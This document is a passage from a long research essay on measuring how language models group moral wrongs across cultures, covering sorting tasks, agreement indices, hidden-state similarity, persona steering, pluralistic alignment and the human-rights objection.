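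For example, suppose a model's "immoral" percentages vary by 5 points between repeated sets of runs and by 12 between wordings, for a total of 17. For spitting, the standard deviation of the Western, Hong Kong and Beijing percentages (11, 42 and 70) is 24, so the ratio is 17/24, or about 0.7. For cheating in an exam (61, 49 and 53), it is 17/5, or 3.4. The model's answers about spitting, but not those about cheating, can therefore help us tell which of the three groups it is closest to.

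A low ratio still doesn't show that the answers reflect a moral scheme. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and three other models on demonstratives (words like "this" and "that") in two languages. The models' answers changed little from run to run, but in both languages they differed significantly from people's answers on most questions.

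### Sorting into piles

Labels show where a model draws the boundary of the moral domain. To study how it sorts wrongs into kinds, a researcher can give it all the acts at once, in random order, and ask it to group those that are wrong in the same way. The instructions should allow any number of groups and name no categories. The researcher repeats this with new orders and wordings and records how often each pair of acts lands in the same group. The comparable figure for people is the share of participants who group the two acts together.

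A simpler version uses three acts at a time. Given killing, stealing and insulting a parent, Anna would pair killing with stealing, and Ben would pair killing with insulting a parent. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* used this format for everyday concepts, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. Pairings like seagull and sky, or pencil and notebook, are more typical in East Asia. But GPT-4o, an American model, chose them more often than Ernie, a Chinese one, and Ernie chose them less often in Chinese than in English. With only one model from each country, the result is weak evidence about American and Chinese models in general, but it shows that a model's grouping can't be inferred from its country of origin or the language of the prompt.

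Instructions affect human sortings too. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* mentions an experiment in which people sorted sentences significantly differently when only the exact wording of the instructions changed. "Put together the acts that are wrong in the same way" and "put together the acts that are similar" could easily produce different piles, since someone might judge stealing and cheating in an exam similar only because students do both. People and models should therefore get the same instructions, preferably in several versions.

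The model may also be reciting a theory it has read about. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, asked 21 models which foundation each item of the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures. The models scored 0.95 on average, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.2. They could have scored this well without memorizing the questionnaire, because the prompt listed the five foundations and an item about respect for authority is easy to classify. When they had to reproduce an item from its number alone, their attempts were less similar to the original than a general definition of the item's foundation was.

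The models know the theory's categories well enough to apply them, so a model that sorts acts into five piles called care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity may be following its own scheme or a textbook's. Acts from free lists are safer to use than questionnaire items, and the researcher should ask the model to name and explain its piles only after it has finished sorting. Khan and colleagues found in a simulated hiring task that asking for reasons first significantly changed models' ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

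### Comparing two partitions

A researcher can turn the pair counts into groups with the clustering method that Levine and colleagues used for their Moral Questionnaire, now treating two items as close if they were often put in the same pile. The researcher has to decide when to stop joining groups, and should use the same rule for every culture and model.

The *adjusted Rand index* measures how well two partitions agree. It counts the pairs of acts that are together in both, and corrects for the number expected by chance:

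ARI = (pairs together in both − expected number) / (maximum number − expected number)

The expected number is the number of pairs grouped together in the first partition times the number grouped together in the second, divided by the total number of pairs. The "maximum" is the average of the two partitions' counts of such pairs.

Take these two partitions of the six acts:

- First: {killing, stealing, cheating} and {spitting, queue-jumping, insulting a parent}
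- Second: {killing, stealing} and {cheating, spitting, queue-jumping, insulting a parent}

1. Six acts make 15 pairs. A group of three contains 3 pairs, so the first partition puts 3 + 3 = 6 pairs together.
2. The second partition puts 1 + 6 = 7 pairs together.
3. Four pairs are together in both: killing with stealing, and the three pairs among spitting, queue-jumping and insulting a parent.
4. The expected number is 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, and the maximum is (6 + 7) / 2 = 6.5.
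5. The index is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 1.2 / 3.7, or about 0.32.

Anna's and Ben's sortings agree much less. Anna puts 3 pairs together, Ben puts 4 together, and they share only one, so their index is (1 − 0.8) / (3.5 − 0.8), or about 0.07.

Six acts are too few for an index of 0.32 to show moderate agreement. If we keep the group sizes in the example and pick the two acts in the small group at random, the index is 0.32 in 6 of the 15 possible cases and −0.22 in the other 9. So 0.32 is the highest value these group sizes allow, and it would occur by chance 40% of the time. A real study would need dozens of acts and should check how often randomly reshuffled piles agree as closely as the observed ones do.

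### Distances between hidden states

*Representational similarity analysis* applies the same idea inside the model. The researcher checks whether acts that people often sort together also have similar hidden states, without having to train a probe for "harm" or find a direction for "purity".

The researcher first feeds the model a short description of each act and records a hidden state. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025), which measured similarity between moral situations, used the last token and averaged over the layers from the 15th onward. *From Associations to Activations* (2026), a study of word meanings, instead analysed each layer separately. The next step is to calculate the cosine between the hidden states for every pair of acts, and to correlate these cosines with people's pair counts. Here is a small example with invented numbers:

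| Pair | Cosine in the model | Sorted together by people like Anna | Sorted together by people like Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing and stealing | 0.70 | 80% | 15% |
| Killing and insulting a parent | 0.40 | 20% | 75% |
| Stealing and insulting a parent | 0.35 | 10% | 5% |

The model ranks the three pairs in the same order as people like Anna, so its rank correlation with them is 1. People like Ben reverse the first two pairs, so its correlation with them is only 0.5. Three pairs are too few to support a conclusion, but 26 acts would give 325 pairs. The same calculation can compare the model's hidden states with its own piles, to test whether it sorts acts the way it represents them.

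A model's hidden states can match people's sortings for reasons unrelated to morality. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compared language models with people who picked the odd one out among German words. The match depended on concreteness, which is how far a word refers to something people can see or touch. Acts also differ in concreteness, since spitting is easier to picture than corruption, and they differ in topic and seriousness.

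A regression can separate these influences:

s_ij = b₀ + b₁W_ij + b₂C_ij + b₃T_ij + e_ij

Here s_ij is the cosine for acts *i* and *j*, W_ij and C_ij are the shares of Western and Chinese participants who sorted them together, and T_ij is their similarity in topic. More terms can be added to account for concreteness and seriousness. If b₂ is clearly above zero, the Chinese sorting explains something about the hidden states that the Western sorting and the topic do not. The 325 pairs are not independent, because each act appears in 25 of them, so the result should be tested by shuffling the names of the acts. As with probes, even a clear result would not show that the model uses this arrangement to reach its verdicts.

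### Controls

To judge how well a model matches a culture, we need to know how well members of that culture match one another. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) divided its participants at random into two groups and treated the agreement between them as the upper limit for a model. Buchtel and colleagues provide similar benchmarks for the labelling task. Their Canadian and Australian students differed by 9 points on average, and their Beijing students by 5 points from a later mainland Chinese sample. A model about 5 to 9 points from a group is therefore roughly as close as another sample of similar people would be.

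This ceiling can be much lower in one culture than in another. In the free lists, category frequencies correlated at 0.89 between Vancouver and Melbourne but at only 0.46 between Shanghai and Beijing. A model whose list correlated at 0.45 with both Vancouver's and Beijing's would match Beijing about as well as Shanghai students do, but it would match Vancouver poorly. Comparing the raw correlations would hide this difference.

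A model can also match a culture's average answer but misrepresent how much people in that culture agree with each other. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, studied this with *cultural consensus theory*, a method from anthropology. They correlated each pair of respondents' answers and calculated how much of the pattern a single shared set of answers could explain. They did this for people in ten countries and for ten models, with each model answering six prompts about each country.

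On religious values, the models' consensus answers matched people's on at least 80% of questions, but the models agreed with one another more than people did. On ethical values and norms, the answers matched on only 34% of questions in ethnically diverse countries and 50% in more homogeneous ones, and the models agreed with one another less than people did. These figures pool ten models, so they can't show whether any single model exaggerates or understates a consensus. A researcher could test that by applying the same method to repeated sortings from one model.

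The reference groups should come from several cultures and, within each, from more than one social class, because class mattered so much in Haidt's interviews in Brazil and Philadelphia. They should also sort acts that speakers of their own language listed. Translating 26 acts from Chinese and Western students into Hindi would leave out the widow who eats fish. Buchtel's list doesn't include queue-jumping, so it couldn't be used to score all six acts in Anna's and Ben's table. A study could combine a common set of acts with local ones and give the model every set in every language. Native speakers should check that the common acts mean the same thing to each group, a requirement similar to measurement invariance in questionnaires.

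Finally, the procedure must allow for a model that follows no culture's scheme. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* calculated how strongly answers to each pair of questions were correlated, across people in a country or across runs of a model, and measured the distance between the resulting tables of correlations. The distances between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, but the Mistral model whose average answers came so close to the Americans' was 1.62 away from them. Each run put all the questions in one conversation, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones and strengthened the correlations. Still, a model can give typical answers whose correlations differ from those in every population studied.

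The adjusted Rand index allows a similar test for piles. Suppose the partitions of five cultures agree with one another at 0.4 to 0.6, and a model's partitions agree with each of theirs at about 0.2. If the model's own partitions also agree with one another at only 0.2 when the wording changes, it has no stable scheme to compare. If they agree at 0.8, it has a stable scheme that differs from those of all five cultures.

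## Can a model work with several cultures' categories, and should it?

A developer might find that its model sorts wrongs much as students in Vancouver do. The developer could leave the model as it is, teach it other schemes too, or let users choose one. Which of these options are feasible depends partly on how the model acquired its scheme.

### How a scheme gets into a model

Base models already match the opinions in their training text to some extent (*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, 2026), and they presumably absorb common ways of grouping wrongs too. In preference tuning, developers then usually train the model towards the responses that human raters prefer on average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) objects that this treats disagreement between raters as noise. Raters never have to name a category,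 but if they mark down cruelty more consistently than irreverence, the model will learn to treat cruelty as the more serious fault.

Some developers also give models written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses a list of principles to criticise and revise its own responses. Anthropic's 2023 list for Claude included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and an instruction to choose the response least likely to offend a non-Western audience. These can conflict, for example over a traditional rule about what wives may do, and neither establishes which should take priority.

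Safety testers check a model's responses against lists of hazards, such as hate speech and non-violent crime. Such a list is in effect a moral taxonomy, because testers will usually overlook a wrong that fits none of its headings. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who shows a model a picture of a clock and asks "Should I gift this?" In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds almost the same as the phrase for attending a funeral, so the gift is taboo. A tester who looks only for danger would pass a model that answers yes, because the answer endangers nobody.

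### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three things a "pluralistic" model might do:

- An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that a public finds acceptable.
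- A *steerably pluralistic* model answers faithfully from a particular perspective when someone asks it to.
- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Researchers mostly apply these ideas to verdicts and opinions, but they could also apply them to categories. Suppose a young man at a family dinner tells his grandfather, in front of guests, to be quiet because nobody wants to hear his stories again. Nearly everyone would call this wrong, so a model would have few differing verdicts to represent. People would disagree much more about what kind of wrong it is.

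If a user asked an Overton pluralistic model what was wrong with the remark, it would explain that some people see cruelty to an old man, others bad manners, and others a failure of the duty the young owe their elders. It might add that in some families the offence has a religious side.

A model steered towards Confucian family ethics would call the remark a breach of *xiao* (filial piety). The label alone proves little, because a model can use the word and still reason only about hurt feelings. If the steering worked, the model would also group the remark with failing to visit one's parents and separate it from an insult to an employer. Researchers could check this with sorting tasks.

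Matching a population is harder. Half of a population might regard both the remark and a missed family funeral as failures of duty, while the other half regards both as unkindness. A model that picked "duty" or "unkindness" at random for each act would match the population's percentages for both acts. But in half of its runs it would put the two acts in different groups, which nobody in the population does. To match how people group acts, a model has to reproduce how often they put each pair of acts together, as well as how often they use each label.

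A model can also match a country's overall figure while making large errors about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate this in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* with two groups of equal size, which here could be the old and the young. Suppose 80% of the old and 20% of the young call the remark a failure of duty, so the national figure is 50%. A model that swapped the two groups' percentages would get the national figure exactly right but be wrong by 60 points about each group.

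Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026. In 29 of them, researchers specified both a form of pluralism and a real population to compare the model with. Only four of the 29 dealt with presenting a range of views, and none of those four did so for a particular country or subgroup. Far more tried to steer models towards countries and groups or to match those populations' answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several views, whereas an earlier system combined the outputs of separate models for different communities.

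Each form of pluralism has a weakness. Overton pluralism requires somebody to decide which answers are reasonable, and a model can create a false balance by giving a fringe view as much space as a common one. Steering a model towards a broad label such as "Asian" encourages stereotypes. A distributionally pluralistic model will repeat a population's harmful views as often as people hold them. That may suit a researcher simulating a survey, but a grandson who wants advice about his remark would get one category drawn at random.

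### Whose ratings of harm?

To build several cultures' views into a model, developers need judgments from several cultures. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) considered 1,062 candidate safety datasets and found eight that recorded both where raters came from and details such as their age and gender.

The researchers assigned the raters to the cultural zones of the Inglehart–Welzel map. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's zone helped predict safety ratings even after they controlled for demographics. The improvement was small. Accounting for zone reduced the unexplained variation between raters by an average of 4.6% across all eight datasets.

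The researchers then asked how many items only one part of the map would find unsafe. They divided the map into four quadrants and estimated, for each quadrant, the probability H that most people there would call an item unsafe. An item's score for quadrant q is

S_q = H_q × Π(1 − H_r),

where the product runs over the other quadrants r. If the score is above 0.5 for exactly one quadrant, the item counts as *culturally sensitive*. For example, all five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries found an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church harmful, and none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. The two probabilities are about 0.984 and 0.002, so the score is 0.984 × 0.998, or 0.98.

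By this measure, 11 to 14% of items were culturally sensitive in five of the six datasets that allowed the comparison, and 3% in the sixth. One of the five had only nine usable items. With a stricter cut-off of 0.7, the overall share drops to about 3%. Some quadrants had as few as three raters per item, and groups that small will sometimes split by chance. The percentages are shares of all items, including harmless ones, although Saakyan and colleagues at one point describe them as the share of unsafe items that a less diverse team would miss.

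Language models did not make good substitutes for the missing raters. The researchers had four models predict each quadrant's judgments. On the one dataset with ratings from all four quadrants, the models did not consistently beat always answering "unsafe". Models fine-tuned to find items that divide cultures did somewhat better, so they could help decide which items people should look at first.

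A rating of "unsafe" does not show what kind of wrong the rater saw. Two raters could both rate a comment about the church unsafe, one because it insults Catholics and the other because it is blasphemous. A model trained only on these ratings may learn where cultures disagree about harm without learning why.

People within one country also disagree about harm. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States each rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100. Most requests were borderline, such as a question about which objects academic studies most often mention in cases of self-harm. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained 27.3%.

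GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings more accurately when it had seen that person's own earlier ratings. After it had seen 100 of them, its predictions for the other 50 requests were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when it had seen the group's average ratings instead. If this holds elsewhere, an assistant could learn more about a user's view of harm from a few of the user's own judgments than from a demographic profile. All the raters were American, so the study did not test how informative nationality would be.

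### Categories from raters' explanations

Parrish and colleagues went further towards letting people supply the categories. Local teams in Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan produced 6,448 prompts in eight languages, each pairing a short text with a picture. Local raters judged a sample of models' responses separately for safety and cultural appropriateness. Advice to give the clock would count as safe but inappropriate.

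The researchers fixed the list of safety hazards in advance but built the list of cultural problems from raters' written explanations. They began with two categories, religious insensitivity and insensitivity to cultural norms and traditions. A language model assigned each explanation to a category or to "other" and generated a reason for the assignment. When a theme recurred under "other", the researchers made it a new category and repeated the process until fewer than 50 explanations were left over.

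The final list has ten categories, counting "other". The new ones include group discrimination, national identity and sovereignty, and "linguistic nuance", which covers words that are harmless in one language but slurs in another. Their importance varied from place to place. Religious insensitivity was more prominent in India than elsewhere, while linguistic nuance accounted for much of the hate speech in the Bangladeshi prompts.

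This comes closer to people's own categories than a questionnaire with six fixed scales. But the researchers chose the two starting categories, a language model did the sorting, and the procedure produced one list for all six places. If raters in Korea and Pakistan group offences differently, the procedure would have merged their groupings. The remark to the grandfather would probably fall under "cultural norms and traditions" in every country, along with food taboos and traditional dress. A simple improvement would be to run the procedure separately for each place and compare the lists.

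Raters within the same country did not always agree with each other either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement exceeded 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore but was only 0.35 to 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. The Singapore figure excludes the country's Chinese majority, because the raters there were Malay and Tamil speakers.

Parrish and colleagues also scored three models with an automatic judge. In all 42 combinations of model, place and language, the models did worse on appropriateness than on safety. The exact scores are unreliable because the judge missed about two-thirds of the violations that people found in the safer models' responses. Still, a single safety score would have hidden nearly all of these cultural failures.

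### Personas and steering

An easier way to get a model to use another scheme of categories is to tell it whom to imitate. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) combined the possible values of ten variables, such as religiosity, national pride and trust, into 93,312 profiles. A model wrote a persona for each profile, and a model playing that persona answered the MFQ-2.

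Loyalty, authority and purity varied far more between personas than care and equality did. In the main model, purity scores depended mostly on the persona's religiosity, and loyalty scores on national pride. Greco and colleagues note that this fits the division between individualizing and binding foundations. That division fits real people less well. In Atari's survey, national averages for care ranged over 1.35 points, nearly as much as the 1.54 for authority. The model may have learned a rule of thumb, that religious people value purity, and applied it too regularly. Its personas also included every combination of values, however rare, and it placed them in North America and Europe more often than anywhere else.

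Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured how much a persona changes a model's answers. They had 15 models answer each question of the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire ten times as each of 100 characters. For each model and question, they calculated the standard deviation of the characters' average answers. Averaged over the questions, this ranged from 0.66 to 1.04 points across the models, on a scale from 0 to 5, so all the models changed their answers by roughly similar amounts.

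The models differed much more in how consistently they played one character. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 33 times as consistent as the least consistent models. Models from the same company were similarly consistent, which Costa and colleagues attribute to post-training. However, neither measure shows whether a portrayal is accurate. A model that produced the same caricature of an Egyptian every time would look perfectly consistent, and it would also look very responsive if its caricatures of other nations were different enough.

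Judging a model's accuracy requires comparing its answers with those of real people. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) compared six small models with 1,282 Norwegians. Three of the models, including both that specialise in Norwegian, failed questions that check whether a respondent is paying attention. Giving the other three a short description of an adult Norwegian brought their moral foundation scores 44 to 77% closer to the Norwegian average. The distance measure accounted for variation among Norwegians.

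The description contained no survey results, but it did say that the person had a "moderate" moral outlook, which may explain some of the improvement. All three models had started well above the Norwegian average on at least two foundations, so an instruction to be moderate might have lowered those scores even without any mention of Norway. Testing an equally moderate persona from another country would have helped to rule this out.

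Andersen and Dichas also tried to steer the models through their hidden states, using the difference between a sentence about loyalty and one about betrayal. In two models, all five foundation scores became almost identical. In the third, Gemma 4, steering towards loyalty raised the authority score even more than the loyalty score. Steering Gemma towards betrayal cut its distance from the Norwegian average from 5.4 to 1.9, though the steering had nothing to do with Norway. Evidently, a model's scores can approach a nation's average without reflecting that nation's moral outlook. They used only one pair of sentences and one layer, so a more careful version might steer better.

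### Understanding a scheme without endorsing it

An anthropologist can explain why a Brahman family in Bhubaneswar thinks it wrong for a widow to eat fish, and predict what else the family will condemn, without sharing its views. A model could do the same, and much of the case for teaching models several cultures' categories requires only this kind of understanding.

One benefit is that the model would interpret people more accurately. If a user in Beijing complains that a neighbour is *bu daode*, a model that translates this as "immoral" and tries to identify a victim may misinterpret a complaint about spitting. Good advice can also depend on the category. A private apology might be enough if the grandfather's family sees the remark mainly as unkind, but the grandson may have to apologise in front of the same guests if they see it as a public failure to show respect.

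Fairness is another reason for a model to work with several cultures' categories. Users who share the model's default categories get advice in familiar terms without asking, while others have to explain themselves first or accept answers that miss the point. Sorensen and colleagues add that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and people lose that benefit if every assistant sorts wrongs in the same way.

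When a model gives advice, it is harder to separate understanding a rule from endorsing it. A model that tells the widow how to atone for her meal treats the rule as binding on her. It could instead say what her family would expect, mention that other Hindus disagree, and leave the decision to her. This would respect her whether she accepts the rule, rejects it or is unsure.

A model that adapts to cultures puts dissenters most at risk. Perhaps the grandson spoke up because his grandfather's stories always humiliated his sister. A model that inferred from his name or language that he owed his grandfather silence would favor the elders in a family dispute. Wainryb's objection to treating people as copies of their culture applies more strongly to software that talks to dissenters directly.

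Nationality is therefore a poor basis for choosing a scheme. Saakyan and colleagues, who used countries as stand-ins for cultures, warn that data built this way could encourage stereotypes about individuals. A model would do better to infer the scheme from what a user has written, and to ask when that is unclear. But letting users choose a scheme also has a drawback, because moral questions usually involve someone else. A husband could select the scheme that gives him the most authority and then ask how to treat his wife, who had no say in the choice.

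### The human rights objection

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested whether less Western models are more likely to conflict with human rights. They put World Values Survey questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, Qwen and BLOOM, a model trained on text in 46 languages. To measure how WEIRD each model was, they ranked countries by how closely their people's answers matched the model's, then correlated that ranking with rankings by wealth, education and so on. The correlation with the Western dimension was 0.28 for GPT-3.5 and 0.11 for BLOOM.

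Three language models then judged whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration or of three regional charters, and the majority decided. On a sample of 150 answers, these decisions matched human judgments 91% of the time. The table gives the percentage of answers that violated at least one article.

| Charter | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | Qwen | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
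| Universal Declaration | 13.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| ASEAN (South-East Asia) | 16.7 | 13.5 | 15.8 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Arab | 13.0 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 12.3 |
| African | 15.3 | 13.1 | 16.2 | 15.6 | 15.2 |

BLOOM and Qwen, the least WEIRD models, gave answers that violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights 2 to 4 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the risk of discriminatory answers rises as models represent more cultures.

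The other results in the table do not support this. BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5 under all three regional charters. GPT-3.5 also agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is, and that men rather than women should provide for the family. GPT-4 was nearly as WEIRD as GPT-3.5 but did best under every charter, so its advantage may come from better training rather than from Western values. The five models differ in too many ways for us to tell which explanation is right, and all five are now old.

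The judges also confused describing a wrong with approving of it. One question asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in the country's elections. When GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", the judges counted this as a violation of political rights, although a human rights monitor might well give the same answer.

The objection does not depend on these models. In the World Values Survey, 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan said that it is never justified for a man to beat his wife. A model that matched Tajik opinion would answer something other than "never" about three times in four. An Overton pluralistic model might also include the view that wife-beating can be justified, since a significant part of a population holds it. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to exclude answers on grounds such as safety, but deciding which answers to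 exclude requires some moral standard.

The conflict is mostly over verdicts, though. Someone could see wife-beating as a husband's failure to protect his family, rather than as a violation of the woman's rights, and still condemn it without exception. A model could explain the wrong to that person in those terms without changing its verdict. The category still matters in some cases, because a husband's duty to protect his wife may not cover her once she has left him.

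### Universalists, relativists and pluralists

A universalist can point out that a beating hurts no less where the neighbours approve of it. If a model gave women in Tajikistan weaker support than women in New Zealand, it would treat users unequally in the name of respecting their cultures. Reformers everywhere have appealed to standards that their own societies rejected at the time. These standards don't belong only to the West, since no member of the United Nations voted against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, although eight abstained. The universalist would find it harder to show that one way of *grouping* wrongs is correct. People can accept every article of the Declaration and still disagree about whether the grandson's remark was cruel or undutiful.

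Relativists reply that nobody can judge between moral schemes from outside all of them. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association asked how a declaration of rights could avoid just stating Western values, and much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule when the United Nations voted on the declaration the following year. A company that builds one moral scheme into an assistant used worldwide might seem to be repeating the mistake on a larger scale. Relativists need not accept every custom, though. David Wong, for example, thinks an adequate morality has to make cooperation possible, which rules out some codes but leaves more than one. It is less clear what a relativist should say when a model advises one person about another who lives by a different code.

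Shweder calls his position "universalism without the uniformity". He holds that autonomy, community and divinity are all real goods, but that they conflict, so no society can fully realise all three. Cultures differ partly because each has favoured some goods over others. If Shweder is right, a model that identifies only hurt feelings in the remark to the grandfather has missed something true about the remark, not just something Hindus or Confucians believe. An American user might also learn from the other categories.

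This gives the best reason for a model to take several schemes seriously as well as understand them, but it doesn't settle what the model should do when the goods conflict. Some of Shweder's informants in Bhubaneswar came from "Untouchable" families, whose low rank others justified by appeal to purity and sacred order. A member of such a family who asked for advice about entering a temple would need more than a fair summary of the three ethics. Shweder could say that autonomy should prevail here, but he would need a further argument, which a universalist would already have.
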